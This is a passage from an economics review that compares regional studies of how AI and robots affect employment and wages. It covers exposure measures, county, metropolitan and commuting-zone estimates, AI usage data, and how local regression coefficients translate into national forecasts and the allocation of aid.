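| Study | Period | Effect on the employment ratio (points) | Standard error | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | 2000–2020, by decade | −1.00 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
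| Huang | 2010–2021 | −0.98 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Prytkova and Petit | 2012–2019 | +0.67 | 0.11 | +0.10 |

Per year, the three effects are almost the same size. The agreement between the first two is partly coincidental, because their standard deviations aren't directly comparable. Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate each zone's AI hiring from survey data, and sampling error in small zones makes adoption look more varied than it was. A one-standard-deviation increase in their predicted exposure, which is closer to what the other two studies use, is associated with a loss of about 0.6 points instead of 1.0.

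The choice of period probably explains little of the disagreement, since Prytkova and Petit find a gain for 2012 to 2019 and Huang finds a loss for 2010 to 2019. Big cities with many professional jobs did well in the long recovery from 2012 to 2019, which could help account for the gain but not for Huang's loss. Manufacturing doesn't explain the gap either. Huang controls for manufacturing's share of employment, and when Prytkova and Petit add the same control, their estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

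San Francisco, New York and Boston are highly exposed by every measure, but the measures differ on many industries. Corporate head offices (the industry "management of companies") are among the top four industries for growth in AI specialists, yet they have one of the lower patent scores, 0.7 compared with 3.7 for the highest industry. Government offices show a similar contrast. In the survey of firms, makers of machinery, paper, plastics and vehicles rank near the top, whereas the growth in AI specialists was concentrated in services. A town with a paper mill is therefore highly exposed by the survey measure but barely exposed by the measure based on AI specialists.

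Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that other researchers found no fall in total employment because their measures of AI exposure identify jobs in which people are likely to use AI, which are not necessarily jobs in which AI competes with them. The same is true of the patent scores and Huang's adoption rates. But Huang's adoption rates give a negative estimate, so this can't be the whole explanation.

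A researcher could learn more by using all three exposure measures in one regression framework, with the same years and controls. Until then, comparisons between county and commuting zone studies of AI call for caution, because the highest and lowest estimates differ by more than 1.6 points.

### No estimates for other areas

None of the three studies reports an estimate for counties, metropolitan areas, states or a different map of commuting zones, in the main text or appendices. Bonfiglioli et al. and Huang say little about why they use commuting zones, except that earlier studies of trade and robots did and that the zones approximate local labor markets.

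Bonfiglioli and colleagues come closest to a test when they give each state its own intercept, so that they compare only zones within the same state. The coefficient changes little, from −1.59 to −1.53. As with robots, this suggests that merging the zones of a state would not change the estimate much, at least when comparing states in the same part of the country. The estimate is −1.20 when each state has its own intercept in each decade and −1.40 when each of the nine census divisions does, a difference well within the margin of error.

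Nothing comparable exists for smaller areas. At that scale, the choice of unit probably matters more for AI than for robots, because software firms, banks and head offices tend to be in the central county of a commuting zone.

A county version of the patent study would be easy to produce. Prytkova and Petit add up county employment figures to get zone totals, so they could run the same regression on the county figures. The other two studies, like the robot study, would need different employment data.

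### Which workers gained and lost

The studies agree most closely on education, with more educated people doing better in all three. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that the whole loss fell on workers without a bachelor's degree. Huang finds the largest loss among high school graduates, whose employment rate fell by about 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, and almost no change among college graduates. In the patent study, the total effect on employment was positive, but employment fell among people with a high school education or less.

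In the study of AI specialists, employment rose among graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It probably fell among other graduates, although that estimate just misses statistical significance. Employment also rose in occupations in the top tenth of the wage distribution and fell in those in the tenth just below.

For age groups, the studies contradict each other. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation in percentage points:

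| Age group | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang | Prytkova and Petit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 or 25 | −0.19 | −1.50 | +0.27 |
| Mid-20s to mid-40s | −0.88 | −0.38 and −0.72 (two groups, neither significant) | −0.45 |
| Older | +0.06 (not significant) | −1.01 and −1.04 (two groups) | +0.81 |

Much of the apparent job loss among people in their prime working years may come from how employment is measured. Bonfiglioli and colleagues and Prytkova and Petit divide the number of workers in each age group by the whole population. If a zone has 30,000 workers aged 25 to 44 and 2,000 of them turn 45, the figure for that group falls and the figure for older workers rises, even though nobody has lost a job. The same happens if young families move away. Huang avoids this problem by dividing by the number of people in the age group, and finds no significant loss in the middle group. The evidence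 that people in their prime working years were hit hardest is therefore weak.

Huang's own age pattern is not very robust either. The coefficient for people aged 56 to 65 is −8.0 when the instrument uses industry shares from 1990 and −0.8 when it uses shares from 1995. The loss among the youngest workers is about the same in both cases.

In two of the studies, the education results have the same arithmetic problem, because employment of people without degrees falls as a share of the population when more residents earn degrees. Huang's estimates again avoid this problem and still show losses mainly among people without a degree, so this finding is more credible than the one about age.

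The two studies with negative estimates also find similar patterns across industries, with job losses in manufacturing and services and a small gain in farming and related work. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the loss to services, and Huang finds that the losses within services were in low-skilled businesses such as shops, restaurants and transport. Few of those businesses were early users of AI, so their losses look more like the effect of lower local spending. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had left the labor force, as in the robot study.

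### Older AI and today's systems

These estimates predate today's generative AI. Their data end between 2019 and 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The AI in these studies mostly made predictions from data, recognized speech and images, or steered vehicles around warehouses. It could not draft a contract or write a working program. Huang notes that the survey of firms ends before generative AI, and the patent scores for 2012 to 2019 reflect the inventions of those years.

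The exposure measures may not carry over to newer systems either, and the model of Bonfiglioli and colleagues shows why for theirs. In that model, the number of AI specialists changes with AI use as follows:

dH = k × (1 − ι − A × dι/dA) × dA

H is the number of specialists, A is the amount of AI in use, k is a positive constant, and ι is the share of the work of producing AI that computers do themselves. When firms use almost no AI, A is close to zero and the last term in the brackets disappears, so more AI always means more specialists. It was reasonable to assume that firms used almost no AI in 2000.

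It is not reasonable for a technology that writes code. Suppose computers do half the work of producing AI (ι = 0.5). If a 10 percent increase in AI use raises that share by more than 5 percentage points, the expression in brackets is negative. Firms then use more AI but employ fewer programmers, and a study that measured adoption by counting programmers would record a decline in adoption.

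## Generative AI by county, metropolitan area and state

Researchers who study generative AI score how much of each occupation's work it could do, or use AI companies' records of who uses it, instead of counting programmers. These data don't exist for every geographic unit, so researchers often choose the unit based on the available data.

### The data for each unit

To map occupation scores, a researcher needs the number of workers in each occupation in each place. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a federal survey of employers, provides these counts for metropolitan areas, states and the rural remainder of each state, but not for counties. Employers' records are available by county, but they classify jobs by industry rather than occupation.

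| Data | Smallest areas | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OEWS occupation counts | Metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas | No county figures |
| Employers' industry counts | Counties | No occupations |
| American Community Survey tables | Counties | Broad occupation groups only |
| American Community Survey records of individuals | Areas of at least 100,000 people | The areas can combine counties or cut across their borders |
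| Unemployment insurance claims by occupation | States | 22 broad occupation groups |
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | States and the 25 largest metropolitan areas | Covers firms' use of AI, not workers' |
| Anthropic's usage data | States | Claude only |
| Microsoft's usage data | Counties | Partly estimated from other counties |

Researchers can learn things from individual records that they can't learn from local job counts. For example, the San Francisco Fed used individual records to find that 20 percent of highly exposed workers, more than 6 million people, live in lower-income households.

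None of these sources reports figures for commuting zones. A researcher can add up county industry counts to get totals for a zone, but has to estimate how many people in each occupation work there.

### Estimating a county's score without occupation counts

The usual solution is to assume that each industry employs the same mix of occupations everywhere. The researcher computes an average score for each industry from its national mix of occupations, then averages these scores over the county's industries:

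E_c = Σ_i s_ci × a_i, with a_i = Σ_o m_io × score_o

Here m_io is occupation o's share of industry i's jobs nationally, and s_ci is that industry's share of local jobs, as before. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used industries this way to make an early county map of AI exposure, which Esri, a mapping software company, has described.

This method misses differences between the jobs at a head office and those at a branch. Suppose that 40 percent of insurance workers nationally are analysts and claims staff with a score of 0.8, and the rest have a score of 0.4, so the industry's score is 0.56. In a county with a head office, where analysts and claims staff make up 70 percent of insurance workers, the true score is 0.68. In a suburban county with only sales offices, where they make up 10 percent, it is 0.44. The method gives both counties 0.56, so it hides some of the differences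 within a commuting zone that a county study is supposed to show.

Yao and Shanoyan (2026) avoid this assumption by using the broad occupation groups that the American Community Survey reports for every county. Across states, their scores correlate at 0.93 with an established task-based measure. This supports using the scores for states, but is little evidence of their accuracy for counties, where the mix of jobs within a broad group can vary more. A county's "office and administrative support" workers may be mostly claims clerks or mostly postal workers, and AI can do much more of a claims clerk's job.

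### A metropolitan index, step by step

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from the Tufts University research group Digital Planet, scores every US metropolitan area. It combines three existing occupation scores, which rate whether language models could halve the time a task takes, how suitable the work is for machine learning, and how much past advances in AI relate to the abilities the work requires. It weights these scores 0.751, 0.590 and 0.296, respectively, and divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights to keep the result between 0 and 1.

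Many occupations lack one or two of the scores, so Digital Planet averages the remaining ones, which can change the result. If an occupation's scores were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the combined score would be 0.66, but without the machine learning score it would be 0.74. If an occupation has no scores, Digital Planet leaves its workers out of the local total.

The next step is to multiply each occupation's score by its number of local workers. Abilene, Texas, has 50 chief executives, an occupation with a score of 0.63, so they add 31.5 to the area's total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5. Dividing that by the 63,940 workers in occupations with a score gives Abilene an exposure of 0.50.

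Digital Planet also predicts job losses. It assumes that language models already do 25 percent of the most automatable tasks, and moves every task the same distance along an S-shaped curve. A task that is 1 percent automated goes to 60 percent, and one that is 10 percent automated goes to 94 percent. An equation based on past changes in occupations converts this into a percentage of jobs lost. Each occupation's predicted percentage is the same across the country, so predictions for places differ only because of their mix of occupations. The index leaves out local spillovers.

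Metropolitan areas rank differently by percentage of jobs lost than by total jobs lost. Digital Planet finds the highest percentage loss among major metropolitan areas in San Jose, followed by places such as Washington, Durham and San Francisco. New York has the largest total loss, more than 600,000 jobs, but that is about 7 percent of its 9 million jobs, close to the national figure of 6 percent.

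### The same country on county and state maps

Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* maps exposure for counties and metropolitan areas, using one of the scores in the Tufts index. It puts exposure at 43 percent in metropolitan San Jose and 31 percent in Las Vegas. Across California's counties, exposure ranges from 42.8 percent in Santa Clara to 26.7 percent in Mono.

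The top of the range is almost the same on both maps because nearly everyone in metropolitan San Jose lives in Santa Clara County. The bottom is lower on the county map because Mono, a thinly populated county in the Sierra Nevada, belongs to no metropolitan area. The wider range in this example comes from adding a rural place rather than from splitting a metropolitan area into counties. Brookings says its county figures are based on local occupation counts, but OEWS doesn't publish those for counties, so some of the detail must be estimated.

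The levels of the two indexes are not comparable. Abilene scores 0.50 on the Tufts index, while San Jose scores only 43 percent on the Brookings index. Brookings describes its figure as the share of workers who could see AI change at least half of their tasks. But in its method note, Brookings describes a weighted average much like the Tufts one, and an average of 43 percent could also mean that AI affects 43 percent of each worker's tasks.

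Exposure can look much less concentrated on state maps. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) weights occupations by wages and estimates that AI can perform skills worth 11.7 percent of all US pay. It finds this exposure in every state rather than mainly on the coasts, and reports that output, income and unemployment explain less than 5 percent of the variation in exposure. But Brookings finds that highly paid, highly educated places are the most exposed. Switching from one index to the other could therefore change a researcher's estimates for the same states.

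The District of Columbia leads many state rankings partly because its border encloses only the center of a metropolitan area. That center is full of offices whose workers often live in Maryland or Virginia. Boston or San Francisco would probably rank near the top too if it were a separate state.

Counties also rank differently by where people live than by where they work. Social Explorer (2026), a data company, publishes both versions of an index for counties and commuting zones, each centered on 100. Among large counties, San Francisco scores highest by workplace (121.6), followed by Fairfax, Virginia (121.0). By residence, Arlington, Virginia, is first (151.3), San Francisco second (141.2) and Fairfax thirteenth (129.6). Many Arlington residents commute to Washington. The index also includes local characteristics such as income and education, so it would be a poor choice for a regression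 meant to separate AI's effect from theirs.

### What AI could do and how much people use it

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, measure AI use with anonymized data from Microsoft products. This is more direct than an exposure score, which can be high even where nobody uses AI. For each county, they estimate the share of working-age people who use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or another major AI service. The data come mostly from desktop and laptop computers, and internet addresses show roughly where the users are.

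Many counties have too few users for a reliable estimate. Misra and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that combines each county's own data with data from its neighbors, a statewide effect, residents' ages and how urban the county is. Estimates for large counties depend mainly on their own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents, depends almost entirely on the other information. For 268 of the 3,143 counties, they replaced the model's estimates with simpler ones based on age and state because of problems such as unreliable location data. Finally, they adjusted for access to computers, phones and the internet, and scaled the figures to match the national average of about 31 percent.

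This is fine for a map but a problem in a county regression, because neighboring counties with little data get similar estimates by construction, and the remaining differences between them come largely from age and county type. Comparing such counties within a commuting zone would reflect differences in age more than differences in AI use. Borrowing from neighbors also does not always improve the estimates. In a test on the five largest states, it predicted use better in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not in Texas or New York.

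AI use differs far more between urban and rural places than exposure does. Brookings puts exposure at 35 percent in metropolitan areas and 30 percent elsewhere. Use is 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026). If use were proportional to exposure, the rural figure would be about 28 percent, so differences in jobs explain only a small part of the gap. Trust may explain some of it. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that more than half of urban respondents, but less than 40 percent of rural ones, think AI is likely to act in the public interest.

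Students are another reason for the difference. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 of the 15 with the highest use have an unusually large share of people aged 18 to 24, and many of the 15 are near a college. A student who uses ChatGPT for an essay counts as a user but isn't doing a job that AI could take over.

The state rankings agree only partly:

| Measure | Places near the top |
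|---|---|
| Exposure, from Digital Planet | District of Columbia, Massachusetts, New York, Maryland, Colorado, Virginia |
| Share of people using AI, from Misra and colleagues | Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia, New Jersey |
| Claude use relative to working-age population, from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) | District of Columbia, Utah, California, New York, Virginia |

Only Virginia is on all three lists. Utah is near the top for both measures of use but not for exposure. The District of Columbia's share of Claude use is 3.82 times its share of the working-age population. This ratio is too high if commuters' use of Claude at the office counts toward the District while the population figure covers only residents.

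Exposure and use follow more similar patterns by industry. Misra and colleagues find more AI use in counties with more professional services, information, finance and health care jobs, and less in counties with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. This holds after they account for age, income and how urban the county is.

State averages hide much of this variation. Axios (2026) reports from the same data that 28.4 percent of people in Minnesota's metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1 percent in its rural ones. Both figures are below their national equivalents, so Minnesota's rank of 38th isn't just a result of its rural population.

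Misra and colleagues also tested how well they could predict AI use in a state without any data from that state. For 1,602 large counties, predictions from age and county type had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates. This supports the model, but it also means that the counties with heavy use are largely the young, urban ones. With a regression of employment on AI use, it would therefore be hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in young, urban places since 2022.

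### Local studies of jobs and wages

Few studies have estimated generative AI's effect on jobs or pay by comparing places. Among them, Yao and Shanoyan's is the most similar to the county studies of earlier technologies. They found that after 2022, employment growth among younger workers weakened relative to that of older workers in highly exposed urban counties, but they found no similar pattern in rural counties overall.

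This could mean that AI had no effect in rural counties, where fewer people use it, or that exposure varies too little there to reveal one. In either case, a regression that gives every county equal weight could find no effect even if AI were hurting young people in big cities. The study compares trends, so it doesn't establish that AI caused the slowdown.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller areas. It compares neighborhoods before and after the release of ChatGPT, using 5 million job ads. It measures exposure in 2018, so later changes in hiring couldn't affect it. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, wages fell by about 14 percent relative to other neighborhoods, after controls for the pandemic, the property slump and stricter regulation of technology companies. The estimated drop was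 about 17.5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, but the 2024 estimate is not statistically significant.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Average wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT. He and colleagues also tried a shift-share measure. They describe the result as close to their main estimate, but it is almost three times as large (−0.436 against −0.151 in log wages), and the places it compares were already following different trends before 2022. Their standard errors are also probably too small because they are clustered by neighborhood.

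Using neighborhoods as the unit is also a problem. People commute all over Beijing, so a neighborhood is a group of workplaces rather than a labor market. If a software company moves its junior jobs from one district to another, advertised pay changes in both, even if nobody's salary does. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how pay changed in Beijing as a whole.

Other researchers combine states with industries or occupations. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, summarize a study by Tucker that uses detailed industries within each state. Tucker finds a 12.4 percent decline in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy.

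*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims by state and occupation. People in AI-exposed occupations are usually much less likely to claim benefits than people in jobs such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

Interest rates are a likely reason, because the Federal Reserve had started raising them in the spring. Exposed occupations appear to do much worse after ChatGPT's release when Frank and colleagues ignore interest rates, but the additional effect is no longer significant when they allow interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently. Many local studies also use November 2022 as the starting date, so their estimates of AI's effect could include the effect of interest rates.

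In Alaska, California and Washington, the risk for computer and mathematical workers did rise after ChatGPT's release, so the timing there doesn't rule out AI as a cause. But among 50 states, a few are likely to fit any pattern by chance. Claims data also miss many recent graduates, who often can't claim benefits because they haven't worked enough.

None of these studies compares geographic units as Acemoglu and Restrepo's does for robots. No study yet seems to have estimated the same effect of generative AI for counties, metropolitan areas and commuting zones.

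### Comparing occupations instead of places

Most of the evidence on generative AI comes from national comparisons of occupations, which don't require dividing the country into areas. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

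Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss. The gap for young workers comes mainly from less hiring rather than more people leaving their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find a similar pattern in the Current Population Survey, a national household survey. They scored what AI could do in each occupation at several stages, from before chatbots to today's agents. Over the three years to mid-2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard-deviation increase in exposure, while total employment didn't fall. The decline was mostly among young people without a college degree,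 in office and customer service jobs. This matters for maps because these jobs are less concentrated in technology hubs than programming jobs are.

Pay may also adjust. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compare occupations within industries. They find that wages, relative to what they would otherwise have been, were 4.9 percent lower at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, and they detect no change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment adjusted rather than base pay.

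These studies avoid the choice between counties and commuting zones, but they don't measure how losses in one occupation affect others nearby. Suppose a city has 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in other jobs, and AI eliminates 100 of the exposed jobs:

| What happens next | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap between occupations | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 100 find other work | 900 | 1,050 | 14% | 50 |
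| None find work, and lower spending costs 50 other jobs | 900 | 950 | 5% | 150 |

The gap between occupations is almost three times as large in the first case, although the city loses only a third as many jobs. Comparing whole cities would rank the two cases correctly by job losses, because it counts everyone's job.

Comparing occupations also doesn't entirely remove the effects of geography. Software developers are concentrated in a few cities, so a downturn in San Francisco affects them more than it affects nurses. A researcher with data on both occupation and location could compare occupations within the same metropolitan area. The researcher could also measure local spillovers directly by testing whether waiters and shop workers did worse in exposed areas than in others.

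Occupation may matter more than location for changes in hiring. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied 9.4 million US job ads and found that the average AI exposure of advertised jobs declined. Shifts between occupations account for about 90 percent of the part of the decline that they can attribute to job characteristics. Location, industry, seniority and everything else they measured account for a net 10 percent or so. But job ads can't reveal local spillovers.

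### What a null result can rule out

Several national studies have found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen ask how large a loss these studies could have missed. Workers spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, so even a strong effect per hour of use would have been small overall.

They express the effect on employment in occupation o as

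Δlog L_o = −q × h_o

where h_o is the share of the occupation's work time that people spend using AI, and q is the response to be estimated. As a benchmark, they suppose that employers turn every hour saved into job cuts. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so q would be 0.36. An occupation that uses AI for 10 percent of its work would then lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs.

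Meng and Chen reran two published comparisons with the Current Population Survey:

| Comparison | Largest q the data allow | q if all saved time becomes job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Both comparisons are consistent with no job losses and with employers turning all the saved time into job cuts. They rule out much larger effects, such as an occupation losing 10 percent of its jobs because it uses AI for 10 percent of its work.

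The limits depend on strong assumptions, including that time spent using AI is proportional to an occupation's exposure. If highly exposed occupations use AI only slightly more than others, the data rule out even less. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI hours rose much less than proportionally with exposure, although Meng and Chen warn that this may not hold for detailed occupations. They also assume no spillovers between occupations, and they chose some parts of the method after seeing the results.

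By the same reasoning, an effect would be hard to find by comparing places. Suppose employers cut jobs by 2.2 percent nationally, the top of the range for reported time savings, and losses are proportional to Brookings' exposure scores. San Jose would lose about 2.7 percent of its jobs and Las Vegas 1.9 percent. If 60 percent of residents have jobs, the employment-to-population ratio would fall by less than half a point more in San Jose than in Las Vegas, even though their exposure scores are far apart. If a standard deviation of exposure is a third of the gap between their scores, the effect of one standard deviation is about 0.15 points.

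Standard errors in the three commuting zone studies of earlier AI ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 points per standard deviation. An effect of 0.15 points would not have been statistically significant even in the most precise study. Spillovers could make the local effect larger. If they doubled it to 0.3 points, as they roughly did for robots, it would be statistically significant only in the most precise study.

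## From local estimates to forecasts of who loses and where

US industry added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, or one per thousand workers. If each robot eliminated about six jobs, as the comparison of commuting zones suggests, the country lost 756,000 jobs. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the national loss at about 400,000, because robots in one zone also benefit people in all the others, and a comparison of zones can't detect a benefit that reaches every zone.

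### What drops out of the comparison

A simplified version of their model splits the change in a zone's employment into two parts:

Δy_c = β × E_c + G

The first part depends on the zone's own exposure. The second, G, comes from the national economy. Robots make goods cheaper everywhere, so a family in Omaha pays less for a car from Detroit. Higher national output raises demand for what every zone sells. The owners of robots and other capital also earn more, wherever they live. They spend some of this extra income on haircuts and restaurant meals, but it also lets some people work less.

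The regression's intercept absorbs G along with every other national change of the period, so it can't be used to isolate G. Wolf (2019), in *The Missing Intercept in Cross-Regional Regressions*, points out a second problem, which is that the coefficient also includes local knock-on effects, such as a restaurant cutting its hours after a layoff. For changes in consumer spending, Wolf measures these local effects using evidence on regional government spending, and fills in the missing national part using national estimates of the effect of government spending.

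*What Do We Learn From Cross-Regional Empirical Estimates in Macroeconomics?* removes the local effects by dividing the regional estimate by the local fiscal multiplier, a measure of how strongly a local economy amplifies extra spending. If the multiplier were 1.5 (a made-up value), a loss of 0.39 points would be 0.26 direct and 0.13 knock-on. The multiplier should be for the same kind of area as the estimate. Laid-off workers spend more inside their zone than inside their county, so a county multiplier is probably smaller than a zone multiplier.

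Chodorow-Reich also lists spillovers into the comparison areas, which depend more on the choice of unit than the other problems do.

### From −0.39 to −0.2 points

To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo first wrote the local coefficients for employment and wages as formulas in the parameters of their model. They took all but two of the parameters from other research. One of the two is how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay, and the other is how fast the price of robot services rises as a zone uses more of them. For these two, they chose the values that reproduce their local estimates for employment and wages. They then used the complete model to calculate the effect of adding one robot per thousand workers nationwide.

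| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Zone relative to other zones | Whole country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio (points) | −0.39 | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| Hourly wages (percent) | −0.77 | −0.42 | +0.35 |
| Jobs per robot | about −6 | −3.3 | about +3 |

The last column shows what the regression misses, and it depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that in automated tasks, a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30 percent. It also assumes that tradable goods account for 18 percent of employment, which is manufacturing's share. Buyers are assumed to switch easily between the same good from different zones, shipping is assumed to be free, and workers are assumed not to move between zones.

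Acemoglu and Restrepo report that reasonable changes to the main parameters make little difference. The model predicts a 136 percent increase in the use of robots, close to the actual 139 percent. In the model, about two-thirds of the fall in labor demand in an exposed zone comes from local services, roughly the same share as in the regressions. These are useful checks, but neither tests the size of the gain that all zones share. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones.

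They also used the national estimates to forecast the effects of more robots. In the more aggressive of two scenarios from the Boston Consulting Group, the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025. They calculated that this would lower the employment ratio by about 1 percentage point and wage growth by about 2. Using the local coefficient by mistake would have doubled the forecast job loss. They warned that the effect per robot might change once robots became common, and that some responses, such as the creation of new tasks for workers, might take a long time.

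The missing part, a gain of 0.19 points, also affects which places lose. If that gain is the same everywhere, a zone that adds 0.3 robots per thousand workers gains 0.07 points (0.19 − 0.3 × 0.39), while a zone that adds 5 loses about 1.8. Zones break even at about half a robot per thousand workers, and many had an exposure close to that. The local coefficient is enough to rank zones from worst to best, but not to tell which ones lost jobs because of robots.

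The gain is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Part of it is capital income, and people in a poor factory town probably own few shares in the companies that profit from robots.

### A national AI estimate that can be positive or negative

Huang takes the same step for AI, with a model in which firms decide whether to adopt it. Adoption has a fixed cost but makes each unit of output cheaper, so only the most productive firms adopt. Huang chose some of the parameters so that the model exactly reproduces the local estimates, in which employment falls by 0.75 points and annual wages by 1.8 percent for each additional adopting firm per thousand.

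In the baseline, AI does a task for 27 percent less than a worker. One more adopting firm per thousand then raises the national employment ratio by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99 percent. The employment gain common to all zones must therefore be about 0.89 points, enough to outweigh the local loss. With lower cost savings, AI displaces workers without making goods much cheaper, and the national effect turns negative. For savings below 30 percent, the effect ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points for employment and from −0.8 to +1.0 percent for wages.

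The sign of the national employment effect therefore depends on an assumption rather than on the comparison of zones. Huang's first version of the paper, published in September 2024, had the same local employment estimate but no national model, so its readers could easily have concluded that AI was reducing employment nationally. The baseline estimate in the 2025 version is a small national gain.

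The 27 percent figure is uncertain. It is the average result of two experiments with generative AI, one in which people finished writing tasks 40 percent faster and one in which they did customer service work 15 percent faster. Huang notes that the figure is on the high side and that the adoption data predate generative AI. Helping people work faster is also different from doing their work more cheaply. Other things matter besides cost savings, since Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed savings of 30 percent for robots and still found a national loss.

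Other results of the model are hard to believe. In the baseline, one more adopting firm per thousand raises output by 5.45 percent and income from capital and profits by almost 30 percent. This is probably because the model has to match local estimates that are very large for so little adoption. If those estimates partly reflect other differences between zones, the national figures do too.

Huang also sets the tradable share of employment equal to manufacturing's 18 percent, as in the robot study. But the three industries with the highest AI adoption are data processing, computer systems design and publishing, which sell to customers nationwide. Treating them as tradable could change the estimated national effect.

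### A different local estimate in the same model

Acemoglu and Restrepo also ran their model with the local estimates for 1990–2014, which shows how a change in the local coefficients affects the national result:

| Period | Local effect on employment (points) | National effect on employment (points) | Local effect on wages (percent) | National effect on wages (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.77 | −0.42 |
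| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

The local employment estimate is 36 percent smaller for the longer period, but the national one is only 25 percent smaller. The ratio of national to local effects therefore rises from 0.51 to 0.60, so forecasters can't apply the same discount to every local estimate. As a rough guide, multiplying the 95 percent confidence interval for the main local employment estimate by 0.51 gives a national range of about −0.3 to −0.1, without counting any uncertainty about the model.

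Commuting can also bias a forecast based on a county coefficient. Suppose a county regression gave −0.29 instead of −0.39 because commuters spread the losses to neighboring counties. Multiplying by the two ratios would give a national effect of −0.15 to −0.17, but the model assumes that everyone works in the area where they live. Fitting it to the smaller coefficient would therefore require some other change, probably making people more likely to keep working when pay falls. (The model was adjusted in this way for 1990–2014, when employment fell less and wages fell more.) The forecast would then be too optimistic even though workers' behavior had not changed.

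The intercept of a county regression would also be misleading, because it absorbs some of the losses that spill over into counties without robots as well as the national gains. A forecaster who added back only the national gains would leave those losses out. Forecasters should either use zone estimates with a model of zones, or use county estimates with a model that includes commuting, such as the one by Monte and colleagues.

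### Forecasts for four counties

A coefficient from one unit can also go wrong when a forecaster applies it to another. In the earlier four-county example, zone A has counties with exposures of 0 and 2, zone B has counties with exposures of 4 and 6, and the zone slope is −0.5. A forecaster who wants a detailed map might multiply this slope by each county's own exposure. The table compares the result with two alternatives, in percentage points of the employment ratio:

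| County | Zone slope × county exposure | County regression | Zone slope × zone exposure | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (zone A) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 (zone A) | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 (zone B) | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 (zone B) | −3.0 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The first forecast is correct on average for each zone but wrong by half a point for every county. It applies the effect of exposure between zones to differences between neighboring counties, but in this example neighbors share the losses equally. The county regression gives a slope between the one for zones and the one for neighboring counties, and here its forecasts are wrong for both zones and counties.

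The third forecast is exactly right because the within-zone slope is zero. In general, a county forecast needs both slopes:

forecast = zone slope × zone exposure + within-zone slope × (county exposure − zone exposure)

(This leaves out the intercept, which is zero for the zones in the example.) If the forecaster has no estimate of the within-zone slope, the data don't justify a forecast for individual counties, however detailed the exposure figures are.

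Now suppose a government has $60 million for these counties and divides it in proportion to the forecast losses. If it uses the first forecast, each zone gets the right total, but the money goes to the wrong counties:

| County | Aid based on the first forecast | Aid based on actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $5 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $30 million | $25 million |

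The mistake is worse if the government helps only the worst-hit counties. If it sets the cutoff at a loss of more than 2 points, county 4 gets all $60 million and county 3, which lost just as much, gets nothing.

### When eligibility depends on the map

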